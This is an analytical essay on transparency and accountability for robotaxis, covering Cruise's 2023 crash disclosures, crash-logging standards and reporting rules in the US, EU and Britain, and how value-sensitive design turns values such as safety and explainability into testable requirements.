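These estimates assume that each car responds to alarms without outside help. Suppose instead that remote helpers deal with the alarms from a fleet of 1,000 cars. If each car raises a false alarm every 20 minutes, the helpers will receive an average of 50 a minute. If each alarm takes one minute to deal with and the alarms are independent, 70 helpers will nearly always be enough, because there will seldom be more than 70 alarms in a minute.

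If a dust storm sets off alarms in 600 cars at once, the staff who help them will fall behind, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. If the cars instead stop without asking for help, they may block traffic and ambulances. Stopping may be sensible for each car, but the danger to the city depends on how many others stop too.

A monitor that compares alarms across the fleet could detect the problem, because 600 alarms in a minute are too many to be a coincidence. One person could then find the common cause and send the same instruction to every car. After the blackout, Waymo similarly began giving its cars information about regional power cuts. An instruction to all 600 cars needs more checking than an answer to one car, because a mistake would affect them all. A second person could review it, or it could be tried on a few cars first.

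## What must makers record and explain, and to whom?

A robotaxi company's own employees usually answer its cars' alarms and read their logs. After a crash, the police, regulators and the injured person need some of the same information, and at first the company controls how much they get. Cruise handled this disclosure badly after its San Francisco crash on 2 October 2023.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

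Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. According to the firm's report, which Cruise made public in January 2024, the company posted a press statement about three and a half hours after the crash. The statement did not mention that the car had dragged the woman, because the staff who wrote it did not yet know. At 3:45 am an engineering director told colleagues about the dragging on an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed regulators later that day.

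Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video to the regulators and let it "speak for itself". The video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, one of which showed the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

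Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the crash. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith is harsher about what Cruise told the public, because the company knowingly did not correct its first statement. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

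The car's cameras had captured the dragging, so better recording would not have prevented any of this. The regulators needed a plain statement of what had happened and a copy of the evidence to check it against. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. The DMV was only shown video in a meeting, and Quinn Emanuel could not determine from Cruise's computers which video it was.

### What different people need to know

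A record that satisfies an investigator would be useless to a passenger, because the two have different decisions to make.

| Person | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to stay in the car or call for help | A short statement of what the car is doing, in time to act on it |
| Bystander | Whether to step into the road | A sign that the car is driverless and has detected them, and notice that it is filming |
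| Crash investigator | What caused the crash | A time-stamped record of what the car detected, decided and did |
| Regulator | Whether to restrict the fleet | Prompt reports, the miles driven, and access to the underlying data |
| Person refused a loan | Whether to challenge the refusal | The facts that counted against them, and what would have changed the result |

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that turns such needs into features a tester can look for. The draft covers users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and the tester checks only whether the feature for a given level is present. The engineering association IEEE published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021.

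For users of robots, level 3 in the draft is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" in speech or text. After a robotaxi braked hard, for example, a passenger could press a button and learn that the car had detected a cyclist. For accident investigators, level 4 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands, movements and main decisions, and the reasons for those decisions. A log without the reasons reaches only level 3. In the Cruise crash, a level 3 log would have shown that the car decided to pull over, and a level 4 log would also have shown that it did so because the software had classified the impact as a side collision.

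A claim to comply with the standard means little by itself, because under the draft a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual is enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore want makers to state the level for every group and to choose those levels through a risk assessment. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals does not need to log its reasons, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi would need to reach level 4 or 5. But the standard gives no method for obtaining reasons from a neural network, and a logged reason helps an investigator only if it reflects how the system actually made the decision.

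The draft has no separate group for the loan applicant. The bank is the system's user, and the applicant may never come into contact with the system.

### What an event recorder keeps

An ordinary event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, requires a second device called a data storage system for automated driving. It makes an entry when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, tries to reach a minimal risk condition, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and some also have a reason, such as the driver taking the wheel. The device must hold 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use.

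This log is useful for establishing whether a person or the system was driving, but much less useful for finding out what the system misread. In the Cruise crash, it would have recorded the collision and the pullover, but not the woman's position, the supposed side impact or the mislabelled lane edge. It also would not have shown the car's brief stop before the pullover, because its timestamps are accurate only to a second.

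The required entries also leave out the alternatives that the planner rejected. Without them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the software ranked staying put too low or never evaluated it. Engineers would fix a bad ranking by changing the priorities, but they would have to add a missing option.

A record of the paths a planner considered takes up little space. If the planner compares 100 paths ten times a second and each takes 200 bytes to record, that is 200,000 bytes a second, or 6 megabytes for the last 30 seconds, about the size of one or two phone photos. Recording alternatives is harder when a single network turns camera images directly into a path, because the network may not compare separate paths at all.

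### Crash reports in the United States

US regulators rely mainly on what companies report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash within five days of learning of it if their automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag went off, or a tow truck had to remove a vehicle. Companies report most lesser crashes monthly. A crash counts even if the automated car only contributed to it and touched nobody. A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

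Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. The last two matter most for recognising a contextual failure. Without the narrative, a reader of the Phoenix reports might learn that a car had hit a pickup truck, but not that the pickup was being towed.

Companies have to report the crashes they learn of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data links may therefore report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. This matters most for privately owned cars with driver assistance. A maker that records less may look safer, so it has little reason to record more.

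In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to add near-misses, mileage and independent checks to its reporting order. The agency declined that May in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and left the order unchanged, though it plans to make it a permanent regulation. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that checking reports first would delay them. NHTSA can also demand more data when it investigates.

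Workload is a good objection to reporting near-misses, which are numerous and hard to define, but a weak one to reporting mileage. NHTSA estimates that reporting takes the industry 19,208 hours a year. If each of the 67 companies reporting on automated driving spent an hour a month on its mileage, that would add 804 hours, or about 4 per cent. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

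### Duties in the European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act has wider duties, but they apply mostly to systems that it classes as high-risk.

| Duty | Who must carry it out | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | The maker and the organisation using the system | Investigators and regulators |
| Describe the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | The maker | The organisation using it |
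| Let a competent person understand, override and stop the system | The maker, by design; the organisation using it, by assigning staff | The person overseeing it |
| Explain the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements | The organisation using it | The person affected |

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties on logging, information and human oversight do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists hiring, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

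It is less clear whether people can already demand explanations. Article 86 of the Act gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Article 113*, does not postpone this right, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems until then, and so no decisions it must explain under Article 86.

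Applicants can already use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to get an explanation when a decision is fully automated. AlgoSoc points out that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR gives none, for instance when an employee makes the decision using a system's score. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was denied a phone contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The company may be able to meet this requirement with a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result.

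None of this does much for someone in or near a robotaxi, because EU vehicle-approval laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and products covered by that section are exempt from the direct high-risk duties. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same section and required the Commission to write equivalent duties into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Such duties for cars also have to come through vehicle law.

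Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with conduct like Cruise's. Under the Act, a company running self-driving vehicles commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information they have required. The penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so these powers are still largely untested.

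### Remote helpers, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have been especially reluctant to discuss remote assistance. US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Markey learned that only Waymo had remote staff overseas, and that a substantial share of Waymo's remote staff had no US driving licence. Each company also set its own limit for a safe connection delay.

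A reasonable argument against publishing the number of requests by itself is that a cautious car may ask for help more often than a reckless one, so a company could improve its figure by making its cars ask less. The Waymo car in Austin was right to ask about the school bus, but the helper gave the wrong answer. Figures on how long helpers take and how often they are wrong would be more useful, and would not reveal how the software works. There seems to be no good reason to withhold them from regulators, at least.

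Companies have a stronger case for keeping source code, training data and the exact thresholds at which a car reacts secret, because disclosing them could help competitors or attackers. But companies also withhold far less sensitive facts. Smith notes that even the number of exterior camera views the car could capture was blacked out in Exponent's published analysis of the Cruise crash.

One compromise is to show secrets to an official who can assess but not publish them. In the credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. Under the amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint outside experts to help. These powers cover AI in very large online platforms.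 They also cover systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, unless those systems are in regulated products.

A company could also give a regulator a hash of its log straight after a crash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the code. The regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered the log, without having held a copy in the meantime. The hash would not prove that the log was complete to begin with. When a commenter proposed similar tamper-evident records, NHTSA replied that they were outside the scope of a reporting order.

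Privacy is a separate reason to limit what is recorded and disclosed, because robotaxis film everyone they pass. Before publishing crash reports, NHTSA removes personal details, including the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and transparency can conflict, since an explanation may reveal something about a person. Saving detailed footage only around incidents would limit the intrusion, but incidents would need to include events such as passing a school bus as well as collisions.

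Privacy also came up on the night of the Cruise crash. People who attended a meeting shortly after midnight told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, to avoid displaying the woman's injuries. Vogt did not yet know that the car had dragged her. Once the company knew, it could have told the public about the dragging in one sentence, without showing images of her.

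## How does value-sensitive design turn explainability and verifiability into requirements?

On the night of its crash, Cruise had only hours to weigh an injured woman's privacy against the public's need to know what had happened to her. Value-sensitive design (VSD) moves such decisions earlier, while engineers can still change what a system does, what it records and whom it informs. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington began developing the method in the 1990s.

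### Friedman's method

*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) defines a value as something that a person or group considers important in life. It lists 12 values that computer systems often affect, including human welfare, privacy, trust and accountability. Explainability and verifiability are not on the list. People mostly want explanations and proofs for other purposes, such as avoiding injuries or finding out who was responsible for them.

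Designers start by identifying the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records software, whose designers often thought about doctors, nurses and insurers but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. A robotaxi's passenger is a direct stakeholder, and a child getting off a school bus in front of it is an indirect one.

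In value-sensitive design, the conceptual investigation covers what the values at stake mean, the empirical investigation compares what people say they want with what they do, and the technical investigation examines which values a technology supports or could support if redesigned.

An early project on web browsers shows how these fit together. Websites store small files called cookies on visitors' computers, often without asking. Friedman's team began by defining informed consent, using principles from medical and scientific research. To give it, a person must learn about the likely benefits and harms, understand them, be competent to decide, and agree freely. The team then checked five years of browser versions against this definition. In 1999, the two leading browsers still accepted every cookie by default and gave new users no information about this.

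The team next built a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived and explained it if the user clicked. While evaluating this tool, they realised that a browser could ask for consent so often that people would agree to everything automatically, so they added "minimal distraction" to their definition of informed consent. The empirical work had corrected the project's starting idea. A robotaxi designer might likewise revise a starting idea after finding that passengers ignore a car that explains every turn.

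Indirect stakeholders can also want something different from direct ones. In another project, researchers showed live video of a public plaza on a large screen in an office. They surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30 more. In the preliminary results, people in the office worried less about the display of strangers' images than the people on camera did. If the researchers had asked only the screen's users, they would have underestimated the privacy problem.

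### From a value to a number

Engineers cannot build "privacy" or "safety" directly. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a values hierarchy to make explicit how such values become design requirements. It has values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) illustrates this with housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

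Moving down the hierarchy takes judgement, because nobody can deduce a space requirement of 450 square centimetres from the idea of animal welfare. Each element is there "for the sake of" the one above it. In *Designing for human rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) explain that a requirement may be a means to the norm, contribute to it, make it possible, or remove an obstacle to it. Stating the link gives people something specific to dispute. For example, a farmer and an animal-rights campaigner may agree about welfare and the need for space, and disagree only about the number.

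An inspector with a tape measure can verify that a cage meets the requirement, but only someone who knows about hens can validate the requirement itself.

When Van de Poel presented the scheme in a lecture, an audience member asked whether anyone who cared about hens should be designing battery cages. He accepted that the question mattered morally but said his approach did not cover it. This is a limitation, because a company can fill in a careful hierarchy for a product it should not build. The lecture's reviewer also wanted a fourth level, between values and norms, for choosing what a value means. For example, privacy could mean that only authorised hospital staff can open a patient's record, or that the patient controls who can, and the two meanings lead to different software.

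### An explicit decision layer for cars

Umbrello and Yampolskiy apply value-sensitive design to autonomous vehicles, with explainability and verifiability as the values to design for. They treat transparency as a means rather than an end, because full disclosure can conflict with security, innovation and privacy. Designers should therefore ask what each disclosure is for and who will use it.

The technical part of the proposal is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that makes the high-level decisions, like the one Kamali and colleagues checked for vehicles joining a convoy. The agent stores its sensor inputs and the resulting beliefs, so engineers can trace why it chose an action. They can also check its program formally, so the explicit decision layer serves both explainability and verifiability.

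The proposal is only a sketch, however. Umbrello and Yampolskiy report no implementation, experiment or stakeholder interviews. They reproduce van de Poel's hierarchy but do not fill it in for a car, so they never reach a requirement an engineer could test. Their main example is a convoy with a human driver in front, a far simpler setting than a city street.

The paper's account of driving software is also loose. It says that cars rely on "decision matrix algorithms", and gives as examples AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and methods for clustering and regression. These are general tools for finding patterns in data. A car might use one to recognise an object, but none of them is a method for deciding when to brake. The paper also recommends involving stakeholders in training these algorithms, but acknowledges that its rigid BDI structure rules out built-in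 learning and adaptation.

Engineers could combine the two by letting trained networks supply the beliefs and a fixed BDI agent act on them. As with the convoy, a proof about the agent would not show that its beliefs were true. In Austin, a remote helper wrongly answered that a school bus's signals were not active. Suppose engineers had proved that the car never moves off while it believes such signals are active. If the car had adopted the helper's answer as its belief, it could have driven past the bus without breaking that rule. The designers would also have needed a requirement for when the car may change its belief.

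Umbrello and Yampolskiy point out that a machine has to understand people in context, for instance when a pedestrian waves a car on, whereas designers usually think of transparency as people understanding the machine. A readable decision layer would show an investigator that the car had no belief about the wave, but it would not help the car recognise the gesture.

### A planner for a hidden crosswalk

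In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Sarah Thornton and colleagues at Stanford put values into working software. They chose safety, legality and mobility as the values to balance, and their test case was a pedestrian crosswalk with a large parked vehicle blocking the view. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also uses a crosswalk with poor visibility, as an example of a routine dilemma in which slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic.

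They modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. Thornton (2018) describes a preliminary version in detail in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, but does not present it as VSD. The state consists of the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The car observes how much of the area ahead is hidden from its laser scanner and whether a separate detector has found a pedestrian. It updates its belief that someone is crossing from these observations, then chooses a speed from 0 to 100 per cent of the desired speed, in steps of 10 percentage points.

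The designer's priorities enter as rewards and penalties. The last column below matches them to the three values.

| Event | Reward | Closest value |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of the path | +100 | Mobility |
| The car does not yield while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Legality and safety |
| The car exceeds 6 metres per second when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | Safety |

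A simplified calculation shows how such numbers settle a trade-off. Suppose that waiting for one more moment costs the car 5 points of its final reward, and that moving on costs 50 points if a pedestrian is there. With a probability *p* that someone is crossing, the car should wait when

50*p* > 5,

or when *p* is above 10 per cent. If the designers raised the penalty to 500, the car would wait whenever *p* was above 1 per cent. Anyone can read these numbers and argue about them, which is harder with priorities that a network has absorbed from examples. But few pedestrians could say whether the penalty should be 50 or 500, so designers would do better to ask them about the resulting behaviour.

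Thornton compared the POMDP planner in simulation with a simple rule that lowered the car's speed as the hidden area grew. When a pedestrian stood behind the parked vehicle, the car using the simple rule slowed as it went around, sped up again, and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP planner slowed the car to about 2 metres per second. At that speed the steering software planned only a short distance ahead, and the car got too close to the parked vehicle to steer around it. When the pedestrian was in view, both cars stopped at the crosswalk, although the POMDP car barely got past the parked vehicle.

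The preliminary planner therefore protected the hidden pedestrian but failed on mobility. Thornton called it too conservative and identified the observation model, which links what the car detects to what is there, as the part to improve. Another likely weakness is the solution method, which assumes that the car will know the full state after its next move. A planner that assumes this assigns no value to moving to get a better view, which is what a careful driver does when edging past a parked van.

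Thornton and colleagues then ran a version in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), presents two rounds of value-sensitive design for the crosswalk, both tested on a real car. These tests show that engineers can express such values in software that runs fast enough to drive a car, but not that the public would accept the balance or that it would prevent injuries in traffic.

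The thesis also likens ethical duties to mathematical constraints, which a planner must never break, and concern for consequences to costs, which the planner adds up. In the table above, not yielding is a cost, so a large enough reward could outweigh it. A designer who thinks that a car must never do something should make that rule a constraint.

### Designing around conflicts

In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) argue that value-sensitive design recognises tensions between values but has no formal way to deal with conflicts that change as a situation unfolds. They define a conflict as a situation in which, given what an agent believes, no available strategy clearly serves its goals better than the others. A conflict can exist without the agent believing that it does. For example, a car may frighten a cyclist by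 overtaking her at a legal distance, yet have no information that anything is wrong.

To find such conflicts before release, designers would:

1. Make rough, cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. Build a simple model of how the car and other road users interact, including their goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. Search the model for situations in which values clash.
4. Show those situations to stakeholders, for instance as animations.
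5. Correct the assumptions and the model, then search again.

A cyclist who watches an animation of a close pass might mention splashing water or noise, which the designers had left out. The designers might then remove the conflict by giving the car better information, forbidding close overtaking, or making its travel-time goal less strict. The search can combine known factors in ways nobody had considered, but someone still has to supply missing factors such as splashing.

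Rakow and colleagues also extend the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to work, by having designers specify which goals the car may trade against each other and when it must hand the decision to someone else. In one example, a car on a motorway may decide how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. It may enter this mode only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. If it becomes 85 per cent confident that the journey will take over 20 per cent longer than planned, it asks the driver what to do. If it becomes 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

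Such rules are readable and testable, and the person who receives the handover also gets an explanation. The car estimates when an answer would come too late to be useful and prepares a fallback in case none arrives. Uber's operator in Tempe had neither protection and got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

A car's order of priorities can depend on the trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, suggests that a car taking someone to an important meeting might put punctuality ahead of saving energy, and reverse that order on a leisure trip. Safety could stay ahead of comfort on both trips.

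Rakow and colleagues outline an architecture but report no test of it in a vehicle. They also do not settle what it means for a car to uphold a value that it may sometimes sacrifice. One suggestion is a measurable pattern, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven. That is easy to monitor, but a car could meet it by saving energy only where doing so requires no sacrifice. Other researchers have tried to make software learn people's priorities from their choices, so far mainly in simulated cases.

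### An illustration: the stopped school bus

None of these proposals includes every step from a value to a test, so the following example shows all the steps. The example and its figures are invented.

The value is children's safety. The norm is that the car stays stopped while a school bus's signals are active, even if the car is blocking the bus. The designers treat this norm as a constraint, so no reduction in travel time can outweigh it.

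The hardest requirement concerns remote helpers. Suppose that, after consulting parents, schools and bus drivers, the designers decide that when a car acts on a helper's "No", the probability that the signals are active must be at most one in 1,000. Suppose also that helpers answer correctly 99 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, a "No" then divides the odds that the signals are active by 99. If the car's own estimate was 9 per cent before it asked, the odds were 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.099. After the "No" they are

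0.099 / 99 = 0.001,

which just meets the limit. A single "No" may therefore release the car only if its own estimate is 9 per cent or less. Above that, the car waits until it detects that the signals have stopped or the bus has left. If nothing has changed after three minutes, a supervisor with live video from every camera may release the car, but must record a reason. This exception is for false detections, such as a parked bus whose reflectors look like flashing lights.

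| Requirement | For the sake of | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One remote "No" releases the car only if its own estimate that the signals are active is 9 per cent or less | Preventing one person's mistake from endangering a child | Check the decision program for every combination of estimate, answer and lost connection. Then simulate 3,000 active buses with estimates above 9 per cent and a wrong "No" each time. The car must never move off. |
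| The car logs its estimate, the pictures it sent, the question, the answer, the time of each, and the rule that released it, even if nobody is hurt | Letting an investigator tell a wrong detection from a wrong answer or a wrong priority | Stage 50 failures with known causes and give only the logs to investigators. They must identify the cause in at least 48. |
| Within five seconds of stopping, the car tells passengers that it is waiting for a school bus and asks them to stay inside | Keeping passengers from stepping into the road or calling for help needlessly | Time the message with real passengers and ask them why the car has stopped. Switch the signals off and check that the message changes when the car's estimate does. |

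The passenger message has to come from the same estimate that keeps the car in place, which is why the last test changes the signals.

Passing the first test would verify the rule, but the rule also depends on the car's estimates being accurate. To validate them, engineers could collect real encounters in which the car's estimate was close to 9 per cent and count how often the signals were active. If they were active 30 per cent of the time, the car would wrongly accept a "No" about once in 230 times instead of once in 1,000, although the software followed its rule perfectly. The engineers would also have to measure how often helpers err, and whether they err more on the dark or blurred pictures that make the car unsure.

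A car that never moved near any bus would also pass the first test, so the designers need a requirement for mobility too, for example that the car moves on from an inactive parked bus within 20 seconds in 95 per cent of trials. If a car cannot meet both requirements, the designers have to improve its detector, or the stakeholders have to reconsider the limits.

The next round of investigation could change the norm. For example, bus drivers might say they sometimes wave waiting cars past during a long stop. The designers would have to find out whether local law allows this, whether the car can recognise the gesture, and whether parents would accept it. If the car cannot recognise the gesture reliably, the safer choice is to keep waiting and record that the driver waved.

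This chain starts from a mistake that has already happened. It shows how value-sensitive design can make a known problem testable, but it isn't evidence that a team using the method in 2024 would have thought of a remote helper giving the wrong answer.

### Whose values count?

Designers can start from a list of values or ask stakeholders what matters to them. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) point out weaknesses in both approaches. A list may leave out a value that matters in a particular setting. Stakeholders may not put an important value into words, and designers may overlook an important group of stakeholders. Some of what people want also has no moral weight, such as a late passenger's wish to drive past the bus.

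*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, concludes that different ethical theories lead people to see a technology differently, and recommends drawing on several. For example, one person might count the likely injuries, while another might ask what a considerate driver would do.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate a partial answer with UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow. Its designers committed to a few values, such as fairness and accountability, whatever individual users preferred. They treated others, such as walkable neighbourhoods or room for business to expand, as values that only some stakeholders hold. For a robotaxi, children's safety would belong in the first group and a quick journey in the second.

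The company that pays for the design still usually decides which values go in which group. Van de Poel suggests using the hierarchy to map disagreements as well as to settle requirements. If parents and a company both accept that cars must stay stopped but disagree about the one-in-1,000 limit, a regulator can concentrate on that number. This works only if the company lets outsiders see the hierarchy. Otherwise, it could consult widely and then choose the number it already wanted.

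### What if the values conflict?

Requirements often conflict because meeting one uses up something another needs. Longer logs help investigators but record more about passers-by, and longer waits protect children but delay traffic. Taebi (2021), in *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation*, discusses airport body scanners, where security conflicts with privacy, and describes two responses. Designers can remove the conflict with a better design or look for an acceptable balance.

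It makes sense to try removing the conflict first. A robotaxi company could route cars away from school bus stops when children get on and off, which would reduce both the danger and the waiting. It would still need a rule for the buses its cars met elsewhere. The three-minute wait is one such rule. It balances danger against waiting, and a different group of stakeholders might reasonably choose one minute or ten.

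VSD offers no formula for finding the right balance, and a formula would only move the disagreement into its weights, as the crosswalk planner's penalties do. Its more modest benefit is a record that shows people which value was compromised and by how much. Without that record, an engineer may make the same choice alone by setting a threshold, and nobody else will know that a choice was made.

### Systems that go on learning

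VSD was developed around software that does what its programmers wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that a system that learns can "disembody" its designers' values, meaning that it stops reflecting them. In their invented example, a tax office trains a network to pick out suspicious tax returns. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the inputs, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a pattern that amounts to a biased rule, one that nobody wrote and that is hard to find by inspecting the network.

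One proposal would change value-sensitive design in three ways. First, it would add seven AI-specific principles at the level of norms. These include releasing a system in small steps, with requirements that tests could show it has not met, and giving explanations suited to the person who receives them. Second, designers would separate the values a design should promote, which become goals to meet as far as possible, from the values it must respect, which become limits that no design may cross. Third, designers would continue the process after release by monitoring the system and redesigning it when it has unwanted effects.

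The second change helps designers decide whether a requirement should be a term in the cost function or a constraint. The principles help less, because a phrase such as "situational fairness" needs as much translation into requirements as the values above it. Continued monitoring is probably the most valuable addition. Waymo's long-standing rule about getting out of the way of buses became dangerous only after a software update changed how the cars interpreted a scene. A company that had written a school bus test could rerun it before every update, whether the change came from a programmer or from training.

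People's values change as well. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues criticise existing methods for tending to fix the relevant values at one point in the design process. They note that sustainability was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. The design process in van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) includes monitoring for unexpected side effects and changes in values. For robotaxis, this could mean consulting stakeholders again as the cars become common, since people who tolerate a delay caused by one car may be annoyed when a hundred cars cause it.

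### Does the method make products safer?

There is very little evidence that value-sensitive design (VSD) makes products safer. Friedman and colleagues describe the cookie project as a proof of concept, and it shows that a team can follow the method and build something. Thornton's tests show the same for a car. *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) adds a case study of an autonomous family vehicle. None of these projects shows whether the same engineers would have built a less safe product without VSD.

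Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their version of value-sensitive design with a German app that collected health data during the Covid pandemic, but they applied the method on paper, after the app had come out. They leave future research to determine how effective the method is.

Studying people can expose problems that accuracy tests miss. In Thailand, Google's team changed its eye-screening procedure after researchers watched nurses struggle with rejected photographs. Defenders of VSD can cite such cases, but many design methods involve watching users, so this example supports fieldwork in general more than VSD or the values hierarchy. The researchers also observed the nurses after the system had reached the clinics, whereas VSD promises to find such problems earlier.

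Measuring VSD's effect on road injuries would take a huge number of miles, but a smaller experiment could test the method's first steps. Researchers could train 20 engineering teams in VSD and give another 20 equally long training in an established safety method, since any extra training might help. All the teams would get the same description of a robotaxi and two weeks to list its hazards. The researchers would then compare each list with a hidden list of incidents from real fleets. If the VSD teams found more of the hazards to people outside the car, companies would have a reason to spend time on VSD. If they did not, the hierarchy might still be useful for recording choices, but engineers would need another way to find the hazards they had missed.
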